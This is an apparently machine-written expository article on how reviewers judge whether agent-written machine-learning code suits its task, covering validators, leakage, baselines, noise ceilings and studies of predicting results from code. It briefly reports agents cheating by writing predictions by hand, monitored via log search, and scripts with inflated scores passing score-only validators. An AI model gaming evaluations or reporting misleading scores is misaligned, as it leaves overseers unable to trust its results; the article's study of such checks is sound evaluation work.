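# Semantic review of agent-written machine-learning code: how reviewers judge whether an approach fits its task

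## Why code that runs may still be wrong for its task

Semantic review assesses whether a program does the right thing for its task, rather than whether it parses or runs. The reviewer, who may be a person or a language model, works from the code, the task description and the program's printed output. This review has become more important in machine learning because AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps to complete a task, now carry out whole experiments with little human attention. An agent's program can train a model and print a respectable score without raising an error, even though the model does not suit the problem, the score measures the wrong quantity, or information from the test data reached the model before evaluation (data leakage).

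### An automated pipeline

An agent usually starts with a written task description and a dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 such tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each task also has grading code and a leaderboard of human results. The agent must build a model that makes predictions, and the grading code scores them against the true answers with a metric that the competition fixed in advance.

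*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), an early and much-copied system, gets from a task description to a model by searching through possible programs. Every script gets a score, such as its accuracy on examples set aside for the purpose, and the aim is to find the script with the highest one. At each step, a fixed rule picks a script to work on. A language model then drafts a new program, repairs a broken one, or makes a single change to one that already runs, so that any difference in score has one cause. The system runs the result and records its score. When the budget runs out, it returns the script that scored best.

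Other pipelines decide after every experiment whether to keep a change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch loop, in which the agent edits a training script, runs it for about five minutes, and commits the change if the metric improved or rolls it back if it did not. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) applies a similar rule, comparing each candidate with the current "champion". *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed public logs of automated research and found that the share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, so such a rule would reject many changes.

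A validator is any step that accepts, rejects or sends back an agent's work. In these loops, the validator compares two numbers. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* credits the loop's success to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous". It is unambiguous about whether the number moved, but no step in the loop checks whether the number measures what the task needs. AIDE's labels for solutions have the same gap. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), the system counts a solution as "functional" if it executes and produces a metric value, and as "buggy" otherwise. A script with an inflated score therefore counts as functional, and since AIDE usually improves its best script, later versions are likely to be built on it.

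### Training, validation and test data

The meaning of a score depends on which examples were used to measure it. The model learns from training data. The agent sets aside validation data to compare versions, and uses test data, also called held-out data, only to check the final result, without ever seeing the answers. A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is almost no evidence of how it will do on new ones. A separate test set is needed as well because an agent that tries fifty versions and keeps the best on the validation data will tend to pick one that happened to suit those examples.

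Jiang and colleagues kept training, validation and test data separate by splitting each competition's training data before the agent started. AIDE received the test inputs without the labels and divided the remaining data into training and validation sets itself. Chan and colleagues found that people, like agents, sometimes overfit: some Kaggle entries did so to the public leaderboard, which competitors can check as they work, so the researchers graded agents against the private one.

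*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gives an idea of how far choosing a solution by validation score falls short of choosing by hidden test score. A coding agent worked for 24 hours on each of 14 MLE-bench tasks and could submit as many solutions as it liked. The submission with the best validation score earned a medal in 55.7% of runs, compared with 60.4% for the one with the best hidden test score (in a competition with a thousand or more teams, a bronze medal means the top tenth). Nobody could choose by test score in practice, since that requires the hidden answers, and part of any such gap is noise that no selection method can remove.

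### Four levels of checking

The easiest thing to check is syntax. A parser or compiler establishes that the text is a valid program, with matching types and libraries that exist. With current models, this check does little to separate correct code from incorrect code. In *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote firmware, the software that runs directly on a device's chip, for 598 tasks. Of the programs they wrote, 99.7% compiled, but 19.9% of those that compiled failed tests of what the hardware did.

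The next check is whether the program starts, finishes within its time limit and produces output. *DoctorAgents* (2026), a system that builds prediction pipelines for small clinical datasets, makes this check in a verification stage that repairs the code until it runs. Passing shows only that there is a result to examine, and that result can still be wrong. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ambient mode every second and report both readings. It wrote the wrong control bit, which left the sensor stuck in ambient mode, and the program printed an ultraviolet reading of zero. A working sensor would also show zero indoors, so the agent took the output as confirmation that the program worked. The fault became apparent only when the agent could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and saw the program still print zero. Across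 all tasks, letting agents read their programs' output raised the pass rate from 79.9% to 80.8%, and letting them change the inputs as well raised it to 89.1%.

Tests and scores compare behaviour with an expected answer, so they can expose errors in code that runs to completion. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 software bugs. It submitted a patch every time, and 44% of the patches passed the project's tests; on 19 of the bugs, all five patches failed. But a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and writing it correctly is hard for agents too. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of four coding agents wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of 291 specifications. Some checks were stricter than the specification and raised false alarms, and others let violations through. A score, unlike a test, also has no pass mark. An accuracy of 83% may be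 excellent or dismal, and judging it requires a baseline (a simple solution's score, for comparison) or some idea of the best attainable result.

Semantic review can catch problems that other checks miss because the reviewer considers what the code is for. However, it produces a judgement about the code rather than an observation of how it behaves. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* that a controller may look reasonable in a code review and still fail when it has to handle irregular sensor data and timeouts. Code can also pass every test while relying on an approach that a careful reviewer would immediately reject, so neither check can replace the other.

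### A program without its model

A study of embedded machine learning, which fits trained models onto very small devices, gives a clear example of code that runs but doesn't work. A typical board, the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, has 256 kilobytes of working memory. *Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models* (Wu, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025) presents a pipeline in which a language model writes the code for each stage: processing the data, converting a trained model to a compact format, and generating the "sketch", Arduino's name for the program that runs on the board.

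Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, then studied how the pipeline failed. They counted a sketch as a success only if it compiled, ran without errors and performed its task, which included reading the sensor and running the trained model. By that standard, GPT-4o succeeded in 15%, 25% or 30% of attempts, depending on how they laid out the same instructions in the prompt. The best open model they tried succeeded in about 11%, and the rest were close to zero.

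One of the failed sketches compiled without error and had the right headers and structure, but it contained no logic for the trained model. It called a routine for a colour sensor instead. A pipeline that checked only that the code compiled would have shipped it, but anyone who knew the program was supposed to classify images could have found the fault by reading the code.

Another failure in the same study could be caught without such knowledge. A data-processing script loaded its dataset, analysed it, and printed a success message with the location of a new file it had never written. The next stage broke when it tried to open the file. Morabito and Wu recommend a short automatic check that the file exists, which is enough to catch this failure. Having reviewers look for such faults would waste their time.

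The study is limited as evidence because it covers one application on one kind of device, its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Morabito and Wu do not report how often the silent failures occurred. In their logs, generation failures and syntax errors were the most common problems for every model, and a compiler reports syntax errors by itself. Newer models still produce code that compiles but fails at runtime. When Zhao and colleagues tested eight of them with compiler feedback only, the share of compiled firmware that failed at runtime ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst.

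### What a semantic reviewer has to decide

"Is this code right?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is the approach suited to the task?
- Does the code implement that approach?
- Does the evaluation measure the result soundly?

Suppose the task is to predict how many bicycles a city will hire out in each hour of the coming month. A model that receives the date but not the time of day is unsuited to this task, even if its code is clean. If the agent's plan includes the time of day but the script drops that column while tidying the data, the approach is sound but the code does not implement it. Anyone who reads only the plan and the score will wrongly conclude that the time of day does not help. Or the plan and the code may agree, but the script may report the model's error on the same hours it trained on, in which case a reviewer cannot tell from that number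 whether the model is good.

Keeping the questions apart is useful because an unsuited approach calls for a new plan, a faulty implementation for a repair, and a bad measurement for a fresh evaluation of code that may need no other change. *TriVAL* (2026) separates some of these questions in a pipeline for optimisation problems, in which agents first write a mathematical formulation and then translate it into a program. After the step that fixes runtime errors, a validation step checks only whether the program is faithful to the formulation, because a program can run and return a solution to the wrong problem. The Arduino sketch failed in this way, although nothing was wrong with the plan to run a trained classifier on the board.

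An approach is adequate if it can come close to the best result the task allows, given the available data and computing time, and if it measures that result soundly.

### From inspection meetings to model reviewers

Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described formal inspections at IBM. Each participant had a defined role, and the team sorted the errors it found into categories to make fewer of them next time. Code review later became less formal. Bird and Bacchelli's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* studied teams at Microsoft in 2013. Developers still said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, but the hundreds of review comments that the researchers classified had less to do with defects than expected.

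In 2023, several studies found language models to be promising substitutes for human evaluators of text. *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) applied the idea to the correctness of code. A language model first checks the code against the task's requirements and notes any that are not met, and only then judges whether the code is correct. This method needs no tests. It also avoids a weakness of older automatic measures, which compare a program's wording with that of a known solution. In one of the paper's examples, a common measure of text overlap gave 0.779 to a broken program and 0.231 to a correct but differently written one. The model's verdicts were right 80.56% of the time on average, and 73.13% when it had no correct solution to compare against. The lower figure is more relevant to machine-learning experiments, where a correct solution is seldom available, but it too comes from self-contained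 programming exercises.

MLE-bench extended testing to whole machine-learning tasks in 2024. Agents had up to 24 hours per competition, and the best agent earned a medal in 16.9% of them. Chan and colleagues supplied a program that checked whether a submission was valid without revealing its score, and they used GPT-4o to search the full logs of each agent's run for signs of cheating, such as writing in predictions by hand. Neither check covered whether the approach fit the task. Since then, single agents have taken over much of the drafting, testing and choosing that a surrounding program used to control. Brilliantov and colleagues found that one long session of a plain coding agent matched or beat four elaborate systems with every frontier model they tried.

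### Counting a reviewer's errors

Reviewers with the same 80% accuracy can be very different. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer judges 100 programs, of which 30 are faulty.

| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer passes the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound code | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The reviewer faulted 14 sound programs (false rejections) and passed 6 faulty ones (false acceptances). Its precision, the share of reported faults that are real, is 24 of 38, or 63%. Its recall, the share of real faults that it reports, is 24 of 30, or 80%.

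Precision depends on the code under review as well as on the reviewer. If the agent improves until only 10 programs in 100 are faulty, and the reviewer still catches 80% of faulty programs and wrongly faults 20% of sound ones, it will report 8 real faults and 18 false ones. Its accuracy and recall are still 80%, but its precision has dropped to 31%, and an agent that acts on every report will mostly be changing code that was fine.

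The false acceptance rate also depends on the denominator. The 6 false acceptances in the table are 20% of the faulty programs but about 10% of the accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that were broken for two checks from earlier work on firmware, compilation alone and messages that the program prints about itself. Between 25% and 39% of the firmware that passed these checks was broken. Someone about to install accepted firmware needs that figure. Someone choosing between reviewers also needs to know what share of the broken programs each would accept. When 99.7% of programs compile, compilation alone accepts nearly all the broken ones.

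## What makes an approach adequate to a task

To judge whether an approach is adequate, a reviewer needs to know how far it falls short of the best achievable result and why. The model may be too simple for the task, but too few examples or too little training can hurt performance just as much, and a more complex model tends to make these last two problems worse.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), divided the shortfall into three parts by comparing four predictors. One is the best predictor possible. The next is the best one in the family the programmer chose, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain shape. Then comes the member of that family that best fits the training examples, and last the one that training actually returned. If R stands for a predictor's expected error on new examples, then:

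> R(returned) − R(best possible) = [R(best in family) − R(best possible)] + [R(best fit) − R(best in family)] + [R(returned) − R(best fit)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over random draws of the training set and write the sum as E = Eapp + Eest + Eopt, where the terms are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same three terms for today's neural networks.

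| Source of error | Cause | Usual sign | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The model family cannot express the pattern | Poor scores on training and validation data, however long the training | A richer family or better features |
| Estimation | Too few examples to pick the right member of the family | A good training score and a much worse validation score | More data or a more restricted family |
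| Optimisation | Training stopped short of the best fit | Training error still falling when the run ended | Longer training or a better procedure |

Even if a model family contains the right answer, training may not find it. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had Claude Opus 5 read small tables of examples and write every weight of a neural network by hand, without training or testing it. In one problem, the network's shape allowed it to represent the true pattern exactly, so the approximation error was zero. The handwritten network explained only 51% of the variation in the target, compared with 86% for a trained network of the same shape and 91% for the network that had generated the data. The pattern was three folds running diagonally across two features, and Claude had looked for folds in one feature at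 a time.

Enlarging the model family lowers approximation error but usually raises estimation error and computing time. Which of these matters most depends on whether the task is limited by examples or by time. If examples are scarce, the agent can train until the fit stops improving. If time is scarce, rough training on more examples can work better than careful training on fewer. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, which covers only simple model families, the methods that were worst at minimising training error gave the best results on new data within a time limit. Unfinished training may therefore be sensible in a five-minute run on millions of rows, but it is hard to justify on 300 rows.

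The number of weights is a poor guide to estimation error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that very large networks can still do well on new data, although the classical trade-off suggests, but does not prove, that some networks in practical use are too large to learn anything.

### Two switches and a light

Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up, a pattern called exclusive-or. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. A program has to predict from the two switches whether a log records the light as on, but a random 10% of the log entries are wrong. Always guessing "on" scores 50%, and no model can be expected to score above 90% because the errors are unpredictable.

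A linear classifier gives each switch a weight, adds the weights of the switches that are up, and predicts "on" if the total is above a threshold. It must predict "off" when both switches are down and the total is zero, so the threshold cannot be negative. It must predict "on" when either switch is up alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then their sum also exceeds the threshold, and the classifier wrongly predicts "on" when both switches are up. At best, it gets three of the four combinations right. It then matches the log 90% of the time on those three and 10% of the time on the fourth, which averages 70%.

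A third column can hold the product of the two switches, which is 1 when both are up and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 on each switch and −2 on the product, the weighted sum is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise. With this column added and a threshold of one half, the same linear method scores 90%.

The 20 points the first classifier lost were all approximation error, so more data or longer training could not have recovered them. An agent could truthfully report beating the baseline by 20 points even though its model had achieved only half of the possible improvement. One more weight was enough to recover the lost points, but a larger model would not necessarily do so. A thousand extra columns unrelated to the light would make the model far larger and leave it at 70%.

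In practice, a linear method may not even reach 70%. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, fits probabilities rather than minimising the number of mistakes. Because neither switch is predictive on its own, with plenty of data the model's weights shrink towards zero and its predictions are little better than guesses. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no questions, can express the pattern with two levels of questions. But the usual procedure adds one question at a time, and the first doesn't improve the predictions. If the programmer has set the procedure to stop when a question doesn't help, it stops immediately and the tree scores 50%, losing 40 points to optimisation error.

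Garrido Merchán built a similar problem with continuous measurements and four clusters of points at the corners of a square. The best straight-line boundary scored 72.5%, while the highest possible score was 98.8%. A network with a single layer of eight hidden units, trained on 120 rows, reached 96.6%. It didn't need a column containing the product of the inputs because it could learn to combine them itself.

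### A large model on a few hundred rows

The opposite mistake is to use a model that can fit almost any pattern when there are too few examples to constrain it. A learning curve, which plots a model's score or error against the number of training examples, can reveal this. The invented figures below are for the task of predicting which customers will cancel a subscription.

| Training rows | Logistic regression: training | Logistic regression: validation | Large network: training | Large network: validation |
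|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 200 | 81% | 73% | 100% | 65% |
| 400 | 79% | 75% | 100% | 70% |

The network has memorised its training rows, and the 30-point gap at 400 rows is a sign of estimation error. Logistic regression has a gap of only 4 points and the better validation score, so it is the right choice for now. But the network gains 5 points each time the data doubles, compared with 2 or 3 for logistic regression. If that continued, the network would be ahead by the time there were 1,600 rows.

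Such forecasts can go wrong. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 24 methods on classification datasets, averaging each curve over 25 random splits of the data. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, in which error keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts. The share was 3.0% for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 27.9% for a basic neural network, although putting the network's inputs on a common scale removed most of its irregularities. The study also tested a common shortcut that tries every method on a small sample, drops the worst, and gives the rest more data. The shortcut found the best method less often when the curves tended to cross. An agent that saves time by comparing its ideas on a small sample may likewise miss the best one.

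A large model can still suit a small dataset if it did most of its learning on other data. Garrido Merchán cites TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Its developers report that it beats all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. But pretraining does not guarantee an advantage. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared pretrained models with a simple network trained from scratch, on 41 combinations of task and brain-scan type. Existing pretrained models did not consistently beat the simple network, although the paper's new model did.

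A larger dataset does not always favour the larger model. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) tested models that generate artificial table rows rather than make predictions. The best simple baseline won on 62% of datasets at the three smallest sizes and on all of them from 2,000 rows upwards, although the researchers had expected baselines to have their greatest advantage when data was scarce. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a rule such as "more complex is better", which also does badly when researchers test it on real pairs of solutions.

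### Baselines and the noise ceiling

Four reference points help a reviewer interpret a score: a trivial baseline, a simple baseline, a strong known solution and the noise ceiling.

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) defines a trivial predictor as one that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with nothing fitted to the data. Its score depends heavily on the metric. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a program that labels every payment legitimate is 98% accurate. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, recommend other metrics for such imbalanced data, including the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. The program's balanced error rate is 50%, no better than guessing.

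For software that takes actions, the trivial baseline may be to do nothing. *FDE-Gym* (2026) tests agents on delivering working systems that, for example, pay claims or decide which engineer to wake. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below the do-nothing baseline on 79 of 95 tasks, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the shortfall came from a penalty for contacting people during the work.

A simple baseline is a cheap model fitted to the same data, such as logistic regression. It shows whether the costlier method adds anything. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* measures this as the share of a deep-learning model's gain over the trivial predictor that the simple baseline recovers:

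> simple baseline strength = (simple − trivial) / (deep − trivial)

If a deep network scored 90% on the staircase light, the plain linear classifier's strength would be (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.5. A value near 1 means the deep network was hardly worth using, provided it performed well.

The comparison is also misleading if the baseline is weaker than it should be. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a study by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers on using machine learning to solve certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods perform. An agent that tunes its own model for hours but runs the baseline once with default settings can create the same false impression.

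A strong known solution, such as a winning competition entry or the system already in use, gives an approximate lower bound on the best achievable score, provided that its score comes from the same data and metric and that leakage did not inflate it.

The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach. In a task with two classes, let η(x) be the probability that an example with features x belongs to the first class. The best predictor always picks the likelier class, so it errs with probability equal to the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The average of this probability over all x is called the Bayes error. For the staircase light, the smaller probability is 10% for every combination of switch positions, so the ceiling is 90% accuracy.

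The ceiling depends on the features as well as the labels. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) gives the example of the letter "l" and the numeral "1", which have the same shape in many fonts. No classifier can separate them by shape alone, but the surrounding text is usually enough to tell them apart. Similarly, if a script drops one of the two switches, the ceiling falls from 90% to 50%. Adding the product of the switches as a feature does not change the ceiling, because the product contains no new information and only helps a linear model use what is already there.

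*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) points out that a score near or above the ceiling (the expected accuracy of the best possible predictor) may mean the model trained on the test data. A reviewer should rule out luck first. In one of Garrido Merchán's problems, logistic regression scored 94% against a ceiling of 90%, but the test set had only 100 rows, and chance typically moves a score by about 3 points at that size. In the four-cluster problem, where the ceiling was 98.8%, a handwritten network classified all 120 test rows correctly, as the best possible predictor would about 23% of the time.

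### When the ceiling is unknown

Few real tasks have a known accuracy ceiling, but it can be estimated from repeated labels. If seven of ten doctors read a scan as showing a tumour, the best single answer will disagree with a randomly chosen doctor about 30% of the time. Averaging such figures over many scans estimates the Bayes error, assuming the test labels vary as the doctors' do. With few labellers, the estimate tends to be too low. If each label is equally likely to be yes or no, three labellers will give an average estimate of 25% instead of 50%. Labellers' stated probabilities can also be systematically too high or too low, and Ushio and colleagues correct for this using ordinary yes-or-no labels.

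A researcher can test an estimator of the ceiling by adding noise on purpose. Renggli and colleagues introduced this test in 2021, and Ushio and colleagues extended it to other metrics. Flipping a further 10% of the staircase log's entries at random would lower the ceiling from 90% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An estimator that did not show a drop of about that size would be unreliable.

When the target is a number, repeated measurements can also give a rough estimate of the noise. One of Garrido Merchán's datasets records the strength of concrete mixtures, and 13 mixtures appear more than once with the same ingredients but different measured strengths. A model given only the ingredients and curing time cannot predict those differences, so their size provides the estimate.

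Without repeats, the reviewer has weaker evidence. If several very different methods stall at the same score and more data no longer helps, they may be near the ceiling. But the methods may all lack the same feature or miss the same pattern. The reviewer can report that a submission matches the best known result, which is a narrower claim than saying nothing better is possible.

### Choosing a method from the data

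A reviewer who could tell which method a dataset needs before anyone trained a model would save a lot of work. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) gave this question its standard form, which is to find a rule that uses measurable features of a problem to pick the algorithm that will perform best on it. The paper's formulation does not supply the rule, but the gains from having one can be large. In one track of a 2014 competition for programs that solve logic puzzles, the best of 35 entries solved 77% of the puzzles, but choosing the best entry for each puzzle would have solved 92%. A method's good average record is therefore weak evidence that it suits a particular task.

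People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that each task needs a specially chosen method. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Wolpert proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved that every learner has some task on which it probably does badly while another learner does perfectly.

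The staircase light shows why Wolpert's result holds. Two switches have four combinations of positions, so there are 16 ways to assign "on" or "off" to them. After a learner has seen the correct answer for three combinations, two assignments still fit, one with "on" for the fourth combination and one with "off". If all 16 assignments were equally likely at the start, every learner has a 50% chance of predicting the fourth answer correctly.

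Real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real datasets far more than random labels would allow, which shows that the labels contain regular patterns. They found that networks designed for images could even learn from tabular data that had nothing to do with images, once it was rearranged as pictures. They also found that choosing among many models by cross-validation, which holds back each part of the data in turn for checking, caused little overfitting. The No Free Lunch theorems are therefore no reason to reject a general-purpose method or to demand a specialised one. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), shows that a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, so a reviewer can reasonably ask what a method assumes about the data.

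Ho and Basu tried in 2002 to measure the difficulty of a classification dataset directly. As Ho describes it, difficulty has three sources: classes that the features cannot tell apart, a complicated boundary between classes, and too few examples. Three of their measures give very different readings on the staircase light:

- Fisher's ratio is the squared difference between the two classes' averages on a feature, divided by the sum of their variances. It is zero for both switches, since neither is informative by itself.
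- The error rate of a linear classifier is 30% at best.
- The error rate of a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar example, is about 18%, because two log entries for the same switch positions disagree that often.

The features would look useless from Fisher's ratio alone. Together, the three figures suggest that the switches matter in combination, which a linear model would not capture. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar failure of Fisher's ratio when one class surrounds the other, even though the two are easy to separate.

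Ho tested twelve measures on 844 real two-class problems and 100 with random labels. No single measure fully separated the linearly separable problems, the other real problems and the random ones. Averaging several measures can hide the important one. In Garrido Merchán's four-cluster problem, a linear separator misclassified 20% of the training rows and the nearest-neighbour rule fewer than 1%. An index that averaged three measures ranked the problem as the easiest of the classification problems that had any difficulty. The linear separator's error better indicated whether a network's hidden layer would help.

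Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested how well such measures predict results, using 16 easily interpreted methods on 216 datasets. For tasks with a numerical target, the measures accounted for 64% of the variation in difficulty between datasets and helped predict which of two methods would do better. For classification, they accounted for only 28% and rarely helped in choosing a method. A reviewer can use them to question a choice such as a linear model, but not to reject it.

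Running a few fast, simple models is often more useful. *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025) explains that researchers call this landmarking when they use the scores to describe a dataset. The runs also give the reviewer simple baselines.

### Questions to ask of a submission

- What would a constant prediction score on this metric and test set? The reviewer can usually work this out from the labels without running the agent's code.
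- Did the simple baseline get the same data and a fair amount of tuning?
- Can the model form the pattern that the task suggests? In the bicycle-hire task, a linear model that receives the hour as a number from 0 to 23 can only predict a steady rise or fall over the day. It cannot represent two rush hours unless the script gives each hour its own column.
- How far apart are the training and validation scores, and was either still improving when the run ended?
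- What is the best known score for this task, and is the submission's distance from it larger than chance would explain on a test set of this size?
- Was the method a good use of the budget?

When time is limited, a simple method may be right even if a heavier one could eventually beat it. *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) describes a study of software projects in which older text-analysis methods predicted effort better than deep learning and ran over 100 times faster. If a simple model trains in ten seconds, an agent with an hour can try 360 versions of it. If each run takes 100 times as long, it can try only three. The reviewer should compare the submission with what was achievable in that hour, not with a competition entry that took a team several weeks. But the time limit does not explain why an agent would submit a linear model after ten seconds and try nothing else.

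## How well models predict a result from the code

A reviewer who reads a program and calls its approach weak is predicting that the program will score poorly. Researchers can check such predictions by running the program. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale with language models as the reviewers. In one, the models predicted which of two finished solutions would score higher, and in the other, they predicted how much a proposed change would move a score.

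### Choosing the better of two solutions

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected solutions that two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, wrote for 26 MLE-bench competitions. AutoMind adds a library of expert knowledge to AIDE's search. Every solution ran and produced a score. The researchers removed duplicates, limited how many solutions could use the same method, and kept 895. They paired solutions to the same task and dropped the ambiguous pairs, which left 18,438 pairs.

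For each pair, a model read the task description, both programs and a report on the data. It had to name the winner and state its confidence from 0 to 1, without running anything. The report was needed because most datasets are too large to fit in a prompt and because language models handle long lists of raw numbers poorly. It took three steps to make:

1. GPT-5.1 wrote a script to profile the dataset.
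2. The researchers ran the script, and a person checked that its output contained no runtime errors.
3. GPT-5.1 turned the output into prose that linked each finding to its consequences for modelling.

In the paper's example, the script printed that 91.5% of the labels were 0 and 8.5% were 1. The finished report contained a warning about severe class imbalance and advice to avoid accuracy as a metric. In the prompt for the last step, Zheng and colleagues told GPT-5.1 not to recommend a particular model, since that could bias the choice. They call the report "verified", but a person checked only the script's output, not the conclusions GPT-5.1 drew from it.

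DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, picked the better solution in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also tested the rule that the more complex solution wins. A language model rated each program from 1 to 10 on engineering, model architecture and data processing, and the rule chose the program with the higher total. The rule was right 50.8% of the time, so complexity was almost useless for predicting the better solution.

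Even an agent that trains both solutions and compares their validation scores picks the one with the better hidden test score only 72.2% of the time. Reading the code therefore improved on chance by about half as much as running it did, and took seconds instead of hours.

DeepSeek's accuracy varied widely between tasks. On the 20 tasks with at least 200 pairs, it ranged from 38.7% to 76.4%, and on six of them it was worse than chance. The overall accuracy is also less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Each solution appears in about 41 pairs on average, so if the model misjudges one solution, it may get dozens of pairs wrong.

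### What the predictions rest on

Zheng and colleagues varied the input across all their pairs to find out which information mattered. The model always received the task description and the code.

| Added to the task description and code | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% |
| A mismatched report | 56.8% |
| Statistics from the profiling script | 59.0% |
| The written data report | 61.3% |

The test with the mismatched report shows that the model needed facts about the dataset in question, not just extra text. Even so, more than half of its advantage over random guessing came from the task description and code alone.

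Zheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of prose over statistics to the way language models represent words and numbers, but the experiment does not exclude a simpler explanation. GPT-5.1's report included what the statistics implied for modelling, so the judging model may have done better because it also received another model's analysis.

Reasoning before answering also improved accuracy. On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek scored 61.3% with reasoning and 55.9% without. Model size made less difference, and in the Qwen family accuracy barely rose from 30 billion parameters to a trillion.

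A good explanation is weak evidence that a model can judge a task reliably. One competition required outlining salt deposits in small seismic images. DeepSeek correctly preferred a U-Net, a standard network for outlining regions, to a vision transformer that needed the images enlarged from 101 to 224 pixels across. It explained that enlarging the images would add noise and destroy fine detail. An expert might well have given the same reason, yet DeepSeek was right on only 54.3% of the 880 pairs for that task.

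### Picking from a longer list

An agent often has more than two candidate solutions. When Zheng and colleagues asked the model to rank up to five, its first choice was the best one less often as the number of solutions grew.

| Solutions in the list | First choice correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 20.0% |

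The model seems to be about equally weak at every list length, and its accuracy drops on longer lists because they are harder, as they are for random guessing. It did 1.2 times as well as guessing with two solutions and 1.6 times as well with five, while the correlation between its ranking and the true one stayed between 0.22 and 0.25. The researchers instead read the drop in accuracy as a failure to discriminate between more than two solutions. An agent that uses the model's first choice from a list of five will miss the best solution more than two times in three.

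### Using a forecast to decide what to run

Zheng and colleagues built these predictions into an agent called FOREAGENT. It writes ten new versions of a script, compares them in pairs by reading them, and runs only the winner, whereas AIDE writes one new version and runs it. FOREAGENT uses the model's stated confidence as a filter, with a threshold of 0.7, because the model had been right more often when its confidence was higher. Because FOREAGENT still runs the winner, a bad prediction wastes a run but cannot put a false score into the search.

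The researchers compared the two agents on five scientific tasks, with three 12-hour runs on each. FOREAGENT beat an average of 73.9% of the human competitors, compared with 69.5% for AIDE. The paper reports this as a 6% improvement, which is relative; the absolute difference is 4.4 percentage points. About four-fifths of that difference came from one task, spotting cacti in aerial photographs. On two other tasks, both agents beat at least 99% of the competitors, so there was almost no room for improvement.

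FOREAGENT reached its best results in about a sixth of the time AIDE took, and 53% of its attempts to improve a script raised the hidden test score, compared with 30% of AIDE's. However, a version of FOREAGENT that ran the top two candidates instead of one beat 64.2% of competitors, fewer than AIDE did. Zheng and colleagues suggest that running more candidates exposed the agent to more misleading validation scores. With so few runs and such varied results, chance could account for some of these differences.

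### Predicting the size of a change

A reviewer who knows only which of two solutions is better can't judge whether the difference is worth a day of computing. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for a numerical prediction. They started each of eight MLE-bench tasks from a solution that scored near the middle of the human leaderboard, so that changes could raise or lower the score.

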